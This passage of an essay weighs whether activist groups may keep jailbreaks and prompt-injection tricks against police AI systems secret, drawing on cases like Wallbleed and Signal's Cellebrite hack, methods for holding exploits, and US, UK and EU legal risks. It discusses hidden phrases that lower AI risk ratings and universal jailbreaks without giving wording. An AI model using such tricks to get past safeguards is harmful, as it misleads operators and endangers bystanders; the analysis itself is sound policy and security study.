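Courts often ask whether state surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and it seems fair to ask the same of groups that resist it. Holding an exploit is necessary if nothing less dangerous would achieve the group's aim, and proportionate if the good it does outweighs the damage. A group should also consider whether the exploit is likely to work and whether it could hurt people outside the dispute.

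Suppose a group holds a phrase that lowers the risk rating a state's AI gives to any post containing it. Activists can plan a march in an encrypted app without the phrase, but they have to advertise the march publicly, so they have some need for it. The phrase does little damage if it only changes how the AI rates their own lawful posts.

An exploit held by a civil-society group may well not work. According to Smart, tools for evading face recognition typically come without strong guarantees. Someone who wrongly believes such a tool hides her may post things she would otherwise have kept private.

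The phrase could also shift attention to other people. If officers read the 100 highest-rated posts each day and ten protesters' posts drop off that list, ten other people's posts take their places. Some of those people may be just as innocent.

Hiding posts is also the use that depends most on keeping the exploit secret for a long time.

### Gathering proof of abuse

A group might use an exploit to show that a police model rates posts in one language as riskier than the same posts in another. It needs to hold the exploit only until it has that evidence, and can then publish the results and report the flaw.

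Civil-society groups often don't need an exploit to expose problems in an AI system. Researchers tested commercial face-recognition products from outside and found that many performed poorly on darker-skinned people. In June 2020, under pressure from researchers, protesters and their own staff, several large companies stopped selling the technology to police. When outsiders can't access a system, they can sometimes simulate it. Smart cites a simulation of predictive policing that showed how it can lead to over-policing of poor neighbourhoods. An exploit is easier to justify when the system is closed and a simulation wouldn't convince anyone.

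Researchers who study Chinese censorship have already withheld a flaw for this kind of purpose. *Wallbleed* (Fan, Sippe et al., 2025) describes a bug in the Great Firewall, which controls access to foreign websites from China. One part of the firewall answers requests for banned sites with false addresses, and the bug made it include as much as 125 bytes of its own memory in the answer. The team used the bug to study how the firewall worked for more than two years, starting in October 2021. In the talk *A Tale of Two Leaks*, team member Sheffey describes this as part of a move from passively measuring censorship to actively attacking the firewall.

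The leaked memory included fragments of other people's internet traffic, so anyone else who found the bug could have spied on them. Two other researchers found it independently in 2023. Fan and colleagues planned to report the bug to China's computer emergency team eventually, because it endangered users and fixing it wouldn't make the censorship more effective. The censors finished patching it in March 2024, before Fan and colleagues had reported it.

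For the first 18 months, the team sent its probes only to computers it controlled, and it deleted the collected data when it published. But the people whose traffic leaked never agreed to bear the risk for research, and the independent discovery shows the risk was real. CyberInsider's *Wallbleed flaw in China's Great Firewall exposed private data* reports that the conference accepted the paper but did not endorse its methods.

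Fan and colleagues also consider a bug that only makes the firewall miss some of what it should block, without endangering users. They write that they would have no obligation to report it, because they owe loyalty to users' security, not to fixing bugs. That is a direct defence of withholding, and it would also cover a phrase that only hides posts from the police, but not the researcher's universal jailbreak.

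### Disrupting a system and deterring its use

In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong pulled down "smart" lamp-posts because they feared they contained face-recognition software. A group with the right exploit could similarly sabotage a police model that scans online posts, perhaps by making it flag thousands of harmless ones. This would be hard to justify in most cases, because the police would notice and could go back to reading posts by hand, and in the meantime they might miss a real threat against a school.

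In 2021, Signal, the non-profit behind an encrypted messaging app, threatened this kind of disruption against Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells police a tool for copying and searching the contents of phones. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective*, Signal's founder, writing as moxie0 (2021), reported that a specially made file on a phone could take over the police computer that scanned it. The file could then alter the reports on that phone and on every other phone the computer had scanned or would scan. He offered to give Cellebrite the details if it told phone makers about the flaws it was exploiting in their products. He also hinted that Signal would start placing unexplained files on some users' phones.

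Signal's threat had little direct effect. *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack* (Pfefferkorn, 2021) reports that Cellebrite restricted part of its product within days but, as far as Pfefferkorn knew, never accepted Signal's offer. Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who had done some consulting for Signal, expected few if any convictions to be overturned, because nobody had shown that real evidence was corrupted and police could check it by scanning the phone with another company's tool.

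Carrying out the threat could have altered reports and hurt defendants whom the true data would have cleared. Pfefferkorn also thought that doing so would be illegal and that police might blame users for files they hadn't chosen to carry.

The case shows why it is hard for a group to use a secret exploit as a deterrent. The group has to reveal that it has an exploit, and the vendor then starts looking for it. The police may not be deterred anyway, since a faulty system mostly harms the people it wrongly flags.

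Signal's announcement was more useful as a warning to courts. A defence lawyer in West Virginia asked for a new trial and permission to inspect the police's Cellebrite machine. Pfefferkorn hoped more lawyers would make such demands and judges would examine police technology more closely. A group can have this effect without a stock of exploits, by demonstrating a flaw once with an independent expert present.

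### Accountability, retaliation and decay

A group that holds exploits makes decisions for people who didn't choose it and can't remove it. Its supporters may reply that surveillance agencies are badly supervised too, which is a reason to supervise both. A better reply is that the group can accept limits on its power, such as written criteria, a vote for outsiders on disclosure, and an account of each decision published afterwards.

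University ethics boards can't currently do this job. The board that reviewed the Wallbleed project exempted it because it didn't count as research on human subjects, and Fan and colleagues warn against treating such an exemption as ethical approval. The accountability objection matters most for disruption, where a few people's decision affects strangers who may never hear of it, and least when each person decides whether to use a trick on her own posts.

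States can also retaliate or find harsher methods. Albert and colleagues imagine a contest in which protesters wear masks and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to special glasses, and the state starts identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. By the end, everyone is under closer surveillance, including people who never resisted. Pfefferkorn similarly worried that Signal's threat would give police who can't rely on Cellebrite a stronger argument for forcing phone makers to weaken encryption.

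Retaliation can also be physical. Agnew and colleagues recall that after the Luddites smashed textile machines in the 1810s, the British government made machine-breaking a capital crime and executed 60 to 70 Luddites. They consider adversarial attacks fairly safe for individuals but riskier for whole communities.

Barez and colleagues reply that a tool can help without defeating state surveillance. Making surveillance less accurate can make repression harder or create doubt in court, and they cite the encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor as cheap tools that shifted power towards citizens. These are imperfect precedents for a jailbreak. The designs of PGP and Tor are public, and PGP still protects a message when the police know exactly how it works, but a trick that fools a classifier is much less useful once the police know it. The stronger part of the reply is that states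 often expand surveillance when nobody resists, so resistance can't be blamed for every expansion.

Secrecy also favours experts over the people they want to help. Milan observes that resistance to mass data collection is still largely the work of expert communities. Agnew and colleagues suggest overcoming this through collaboration and simpler tools, such as Glaze, which lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators can't copy their style. But Glaze is public, and a group that released its jailbreaks in a similar tool would lose the secrecy it wanted.

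Even a small group can at least tell people that their posts would carry its exploit. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) presents a case in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant that nobody can repair and nobody will ever exploit. Telling patients might frighten some into giving up a device that prolongs their lives, but not telling them denies them an informed choice. Telling them also can't lower the risk from the flaw. People whose posts would carry an exploit have a stronger claim to know, since they can avoid the risk of punishment by refusing. The plan Signal hinted at would have denied its users that choice.

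A rule that allows exploits for good causes will also attract people with harmful aims. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) tries to prevent this by defining its subject as attacks that have a legitimate human-rights or humanitarian motive and introduce no new kind of societal harm. But most groups consider their own motives legitimate. Pfefferkorn pointed out that Signal's announcement could help people accused of storming the US Capitol in January 2021, since police had used Cellebrite on some of their phones.

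Agnew and colleagues accept that if everyone has a say in how others use AI on them, people will sometimes resist beneficial systems. That is reasonable for a tool that affects only the user's own data. A group could therefore ask whether it would accept its worst opponents following the same rule. It might accept that anyone may keep a trick that hides only their own lawful posts, but it could hardly accept that any group convinced of its cause may keep a universal jailbreak, because an armed militia could claim the same right.

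Adversarial tools also become less effective over time. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair that defeated a common face-detection program of the time. By 2021 he considered it no longer relevant. "Attacking makes them stronger," he said of neural networks, according to HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021). Developers can train a system on the attacks they know about, so Harvey's point applies less to unpublished methods. But each use gives the operator another chance to notice the method. A group that relied on jailbreaks would therefore need a steady supply of new ones, which would require more researchers and money and leave the group with more secrets to guard.

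Some protests don't depend on the technique working. Members of the Dazzle Club walked through London with painted faces mainly to object to police face recognition. Harvey concluded that effective resistance has to be collective.

### Citizen Lab and the Cyber Partisans

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigates spyware that governments use against journalists and activists. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, sent it suspicious text messages. Citizen Lab and the security company Lookout found that the links in them exploited three iPhone zero-days. They told Apple, which released a patch about ten days later. In September 2021 Citizen Lab sent Apple another exploit, which it had found on a Saudi activist's phone and attributed to the Israeli company NSO Group. Apple released a patch within a week.

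The flaws in these cases were in the victims' own phones, so Apple's patches protected the people under surveillance and took a weapon away from the governments watching them. Repairing a police model may do the opposite, so these cases don't justify reporting every flaw. Jonathon Penney of Citizen Lab co-wrote work urging vendors not to harden systems against protesters, which is consistent with reporting the phone flaws because both positions favour the people being watched. The Citizen Lab precedent does apply directly to a jailbreak that lets an officer get past a model's refusals, and a group that finds one should report it.

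The Belarusian Cyber Partisans attack the state itself. The anonymous hackers formed the group after Belarus's disputed presidential election of August 2020. In 2021 they copied large police and passport databases and gave material from them to journalists. In January 2022 they encrypted servers of the state railway and offered to restore them if the government kept Russian troops out of the country and released 50 political prisoners who needed medical care. They said they had deliberately avoided safety systems. In July 2025 they and another group claimed responsibility for an attack on the Russian airline Aeroflot, which had to cancel dozens of flights.

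The Partisans have a strong claim of necessity, because Belarusians can't vote their government out or expect the courts to restrain it. Their leaks also gave outsiders evidence that would have been hard to get any other way. Their attempts at coercion are harder to defend. The railway attack disrupted ticket sales for ordinary travellers, and the government met neither demand. The group's care with the safety systems shows they thought about bystanders, but passengers had only the hackers' word that they had judged the danger correctly.

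Neither example is quite a stockpile. Citizen Lab reports the exploits it finds, and the Partisans are publicly known for attacks they have carried out, using conventional hacking rather than jailbreaks. A group that kept exploits secret for years would give up the protection that Citizen Lab's reports provide, and might achieve none of what the Partisans have.

### Where courts work and where they don't

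Working courts weaken the argument that civil-society groups need exploits, because people can challenge a system without breaking it. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government program that scored people for their risk of welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Later that year the Court of Appeal in London ruled that police in South Wales had used live face recognition unlawfully. Smart argues that bans are often a better answer than evasion, since people don't need to hide from a system the police aren't allowed to use.

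Barez and colleagues argue against relying on policy because many regulators can't check whether a closed system obeys the law. They also respond to the fear that technical fixes make bad systems respectable, arguing that people still need tools before a ban takes effect, and afterwards if officials ignore it. As examples of oversight failing in democracies, they note that Dutch members of parliament learned about SyRI, a program that flags likely fraudsters, only after leaks, and that courts have reviewed live face recognition at protests months after the police used it. The Dutch judgment came about six years after the legislation behind SyRI, a long time for anyone wrongly flagged.

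Whether a group may hold an exploit therefore depends mainly on whether the people subject to that particular system can get a remedy in time. This can differ within one country. A citizen whose post is flagged by the police may be able to sue, while a migrant may be deported before a judge hears the case. In a democracy, the lack of a timely remedy might justify keeping a narrow exploit while a lawsuit is pending, but not permanently.

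In a state without independent courts, groups can show necessity much more easily, and reporting an exploit to a local vendor may only strengthen the police. Retaliation is also likely to be worse. The danger to strangers doesn't change, because a universal jailbreak for a commercial model is just as useful to a criminal in another country. Living under a dictatorship can justify keeping an exploit that hides posts from the secret police, but hardly one that also helps people build weapons.

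A group with several findings can handle each one differently. In 2025, researchers studying the Great Firewall told the Chinese authorities about a flaw that attackers could use to cut off ordinary users' connections. They had also found a way to overload part of the censorship system, which they shared first with people who build tools for getting around censorship and then published. The researcher in the police case can't split her finding this way, because the same wording that might hide a post also unlocks everything else.

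## Ways to hold an exploit and their legal risks

The researcher can still reveal some facts about the jailbreak, such as that it exists or when she found it, without revealing its wording. These arrangements differ in how well they protect the people the police watch, and some expose her to a lawsuit or prosecution.

### Announcing a flaw without the method

She could describe what her jailbreak produces but not how it works, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave did with the xAI jailbreak. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, began publishing announcements with even less detail. About a week after it reports a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the date its deadline expires.

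If a researcher announces an exploit but withholds its wording, the public learns that the safeguard can fail, and the people whose posts the police read learn that the ratings may be unreliable. The police don't learn what to look for, so a trick that hides posts may keep working. But the developer may learn nearly everything, because the researcher tested her wording on a hosted model. The company's logs probably contain it, and staff can use the name and date in her announcement to find it. She avoids this only if she found the exploit on an open-weight model running on her own computer.

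Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty programmes to allow such announcements. They propose a confidentiality agreement that would cover full prompts and harmful answers but allow participants to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

### Proving when she knew

A cryptographic hash lets her prove later what she knew on a certain day. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file that produces the same string.

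1. She writes a file containing the wording, the model's version, the date and the answers she got.
2. She adds a long random number to the file.
3. She computes the hash and publishes it somewhere that records dates independently of her, such as a newspaper or a public timestamping service.
4. When she wants to prove her claim, she releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

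The random number is necessary because jailbreaks can be short enough to guess. If an attacker could narrow the file down to a billion candidates, a computer that tries a billion a second would find the right one within a second. A 128-bit random number multiplies the number of candidates by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any computer to try.

Until she releases the file, outsiders learn only that she has committed to something, and the subjects keep whatever protection the exploit gave them. She could later use the hash to settle who found the jailbreak first, or to help show that the model was already vulnerable when the police relied on it. The hash can't show that the jailbreak worked, because she could have invented the model's answers, so she also needs a witness to try it at the time. A dishonest holder could publish hashes of a hundred different guesses and reveal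 only the one that proved right. The proof also depends on her keeping the file, which she might otherwise have deleted.

### Placing the details with someone else

A trusted third party can hold the details under written conditions, such as releasing them to the developer on a fixed date or as soon as someone else starts using the jailbreak. The closest existing body is the CERT Coordination Center. Longpre and colleagues found that its form accepts reports about any system and lets reporters stay anonymous. But its job is to get flaws repaired, and it normally publishes 45 days after a report, whether or not a patch exists. A law firm or university might keep a secret for longer, but it would then become a target for thieves and court orders.

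A group can avoid giving any one person the whole secret by encrypting the file and dividing the key among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. In its simplest version, any two people can rebuild the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a line through only one point could cross the axis at any height. To require three people, the group uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

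If each of the five keepers has a 10 per cent chance of losing her share to a thief within a year, the chance that the thief gets at least three shares is (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one person keeps everything. This assumes that the thefts are independent, but an agency that breaks into one keeper's computer will probably try the others. A court can also order all five to cooperate. Splitting the key doesn't protect a one-sentence jailbreak that the finder has memorised.

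### Deadlines, evidence and warnings

If the researcher chooses a deadline, she sends the developer the full details and the date she will publish them. She then confirms that someone has received them, helps staff reproduce the jailbreak, and extends the deadline only for a stated reason. Project Zero allows 90 days for most flaws and seven for those that attackers are already using. The public learns the details after the fix or at the deadline. The fix ends any protection the jailbreak gave the subjects, except on copies it doesn't reach. A deadline is therefore better suited to a jailbreak that gets officials past a model's refusals than to one that hides posts.

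A ninety-day deadline would have been long enough for the narrow Fable 5 jailbreak, which Anthropic blocked in less than three weeks. It may be too short for a whole class of jailbreaks, and the holder would then have to back down or publish a jailbreak that still works. She can avoid this by promising to publish only a description on the final day. She should also never offer to stay silent in return for money or a change of policy, because that could look like extortion.

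A court, a regulator or a journalist may need only the results. An independent expert could run the test in front of a judge while the method stays in a sealed file, but the other side can often demand to examine the method. The FBI had this problem after it hacked visitors to a child-abuse website to identify them. In 2016 a judge excluded its evidence against one of them, Jay Michaud, because the FBI wouldn't show the defence its exploit. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2017 to keep the exploit secret. A group that sues the police might likewise have to reveal its method or lose its evidence.

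A regulator with inspection powers can run its own tests. EU law requires each member state to give its data-protection authority access to the personal data that police process. But the regulator may pass the method to the police so that they can repair their system. Journalists can publish the results and leave out the method, but the newsroom's computers then also hold a copy of it. In each case the subjects stay protected only while the recipient keeps the method secret.

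A warning to the people being monitored may not need to include the exploit. A group can tell them that the police use AI to rate public posts and that the ratings are unreliable, and explain what to keep off public accounts and how to challenge a decision. The police learn little from this, and the precautions still work after the exploit is patched. But those people have to take the precautions themselves, and some may stop posting lawful opinions. A warning that does include the exploit amounts to publication if it goes to thousands of people, even in a closed chat group.

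### A review that a group could run

A group that keeps an exploit under any of these arrangements also needs a rule for when to stop. One possible procedure has seven steps.

1. Within two days of a discovery, a member who didn't make it describes what the exploit does and whom it could harm, leaving out the wording.
2. A panel of seven reads the description. Three members come from communities that the system watches. The others are a security specialist, a lawyer, someone who speaks for the model's other users, and an outsider with no stake in the cause. Only the specialist sees the method.
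3. The panel applies written criteria. It must disclose any exploit that also helps with weapons or serious crime, endangers bystanders, or gets officials past a model's refusals. It may keep another exploit only for a named purpose that no safer means would achieve, and only if the subjects can't get a remedy in time.
4. Keeping the exploit takes five votes out of seven. Without them, the group reports it to the developer or a coordinating body.
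5. Permission expires after 90 days, and the panel can renew it at most three times.
6. If there are signs that someone else has found the exploit or is misusing it, the panel meets within one working day. It discloses the exploit if strangers are in danger.
7. The group publishes how many exploits it is keeping and, after each disclosure, its reasons for having kept that one.

The VEP has counterparts to the default, the repeated reviews, the one-day response and the published totals, but it has no seats for the people under surveillance. The 90-day expiry period is also much shorter than the VEP's yearly review cycle. In RAND's survival table, 21 per cent of software exploits became public within a year, which at a steady rate would be about 6 per cent in 90 days (1 − 0.79^(90/365)). Jailbreaks may well become public faster, so even 90 days could be too long.

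A small group would struggle to make its panel independent because the group can replace a troublesome panellist, whereas the NSA can't replace the Commerce Department. The group also can't check the developer's logs for signs of misuse, and asking the developer whether it has seen a particular attack would reveal the attack.

The hardest requirement is keeping the exploit secure from a state, which even the NSA failed to do. A state can infect an activist's phone with spyware and read a file when the activist opens it, so disk encryption doesn't prevent this. It can also search an office, recruit an informer or order the developer to hand over logs. In Britain, police can obtain a notice requiring someone to hand over an encryption key, and refusal can bring two years in prison, or five in a national-security case.

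A group can reduce the risk of theft by keeping a single copy of the exploit on a computer that never goes online and that only two people can use. It can't expect this to stop a state that knows the exploit exists and badly wants it. Often the group should keep the test results and delete the method, but only if it doesn't yet expect an investigation or a lawsuit, because destroying evidence can be a crime.

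### United States

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in a way its terms of service forbid might violate the act. Court rulings have since reduced that risk. The course notes *Cfaa Dmca and Security Research* (2021) report that in 2020, in a case brought by researchers of online discrimination, a federal court ruled that breaking terms of service doesn't violate the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* a year later, the Supreme Court made liability depend on whether the "gates" to part of a computer are up or down for a given user, not on the user's reason for entering.

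It is unclear whether a model's refusals count as a gate. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that they do. He compares a jailbreak to SQL injection, an attack that gets a database to reveal restricted records, and he counts text that a model generates on the spot as information obtained. He acknowledges an objection based on the work of the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a real barrier rather than a speed bump.

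A decision under a different law favors researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the government refused researchers an exemption to test whether AI systems are trustworthy. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that section 1201 didn't cover what the researchers described. A model processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, someone who opens a new account after a ban logs in with valid credentials, and a rate limit restricts use without requiring a password. Hacking the login system could still break the law, and the Office added that its conclusion was "not an approval of this conduct".

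The same reasoning suggests that a jailbreak doesn't open a gate under the CFAA, since the user already has permission to send prompts. That seems the better reading for a trained refusal, which is only a tendency in how the model answers. Kilovaty's argument is stronger for a separate classifier that blocks answers, although the Copyright Office treated such filters the same way as trained refusals. The Office's view doesn't bind a court interpreting the CFAA.

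The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers can now answer threats under section 1201 but still have no clear safe harbour. Those who test for discrimination or other faults that aren't security flaws have the least protection. The next rulemaking on exemptions is already under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters of new exemptions must send their first comments by December 7, 2026, and the renewed exemptions will run from October 2027.

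Under a 2022 policy set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research or mere breaches of terms of service. The researcher must have accessed the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must have tried to avoid harm. The findings must also serve primarily to make that class of service, or its users, safer. Someone who reports a jailbreak fits this description, but someone who keeps one to hide protesters' posts from a police system probably doesn't, because the protesters aren't that system's users. Jones reports in *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that "solely" leaves out much real research.

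Companies can still sue, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022). A CFAA lawsuit usually requires a loss of at least $5,000. In *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2022), Pfefferkorn describes her study of whether the cost of repairing a disclosed flaw counts towards that sum. The Supreme Court had suggested in *Van Buren* that only technological harm should count, but she found that lower courts followed this suggestion only where their own precedents were already narrow. In some courts, then, the cost of fixing a flaw that a researcher reports could count towards the loss the company needs to sue the researcher.

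*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers protect good-faith researchers from such lawsuits. A company's promise covers only civil claims and doesn't prevent prosecution. Legal protection also doesn't prevent account suspensions. One team whose work the Copyright Office considered left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study partly because repeated failures led to suspensions. Some disclosure policies already contain a safe harbour, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it may not apply where the policy excludes jailbreaks. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would protect private bodies that share information about AI security risks in good faith, but only from antitrust law.

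Keeping the text of a jailbreak doesn't violate the CFAA, but keeping its output may break other laws. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime even for a researcher who wants to report them. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this. The First Amendment protects much published research, but a holder who gives someone a working exploit, knowing that person will attack a particular system, may be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the attack.

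Using an exploit on a government system carries the greatest risk. The course notes *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) list separate offences for espionage and for trespass on federal systems. Someone who hides an instruction in a public post never logs in to a government computer, and *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that such prompt injection may fall outside the CFAA. But the law also punishes anyone who knowingly sends information or a command and thereby intentionally causes damage, defined as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that a falsified risk rating is damage. If the computer serves the federal government in justice, defence or national security, the offence can be a felony even without $5,000 in losses. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, so an agency might legally use an exploit that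 could send a protester to prison.

Judges can also punish prompt injection without relying on hacking law. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, hid white text in his filings that told any AI reading them to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd gaps on the printed pages and sanctioned him on August 6, 2026, for breaching the duty of good faith in court filings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, think this is the first American decision of its kind. In *Prompt Injection Hacking* they also warn of trade-secret claims. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) also warns that researchers who feed a model false information may come under fraud laws.

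### United Kingdom

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly seek unauthorised access to a program or data. It is unclear whether that covers a paying customer who jailbreaks a public model. The Act also sets a maximum of two years in prison for obtaining a tool in order to commit a computer offence, or for supplying one in the belief that somebody is likely to commit such an offence with it. Since a tool can be electronic data under the Act, a text file containing a jailbreak may qualify, and a group that shares one with protesters could be liable even if it hopes they never use it.

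A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about doing so. Planting text to lower a police risk rating fits this offence more easily than it fits the American rule on access. If an unauthorised act seriously damages national security, or creates a significant risk of doing so, the maximum can be life imprisonment.

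The Act has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. That defence would do little to protect a group that withholds the vulnerabilities it finds.

### European Union

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right" when the intruder gets past a security measure, though they may exempt minor cases. National courts must decide whether a model's trained refusal is such a measure. The directive's rule on tools covers people who obtain or distribute them intending that someone commit an offence, so holding an exploit for research or defence is safer than distributing it to people who plan to interfere with a system. Interference with critical infrastructure, which can include government networks,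 must carry a maximum sentence of at least five years.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 makes it easier to report a flaw by requiring each member state to name a response team that coordinates disclosure and accepts anonymous reports. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act have had to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. It isn't clear that this rule covers jailbreaks of hosted models, but if it does, a holder who tells a developer about active misuse will in effect be telling governments too.

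The directives leave most decisions about prosecuting researchers to the member states. Belgium has protected good-faith hackers by statute since 2023, even when the system's owner did not invite them to test it. To qualify, they must do no more than necessary to prove the flaw, report it promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's agreement before they publish. A researcher who kept her jailbreak secret to protect people from the police would not meet those conditions.
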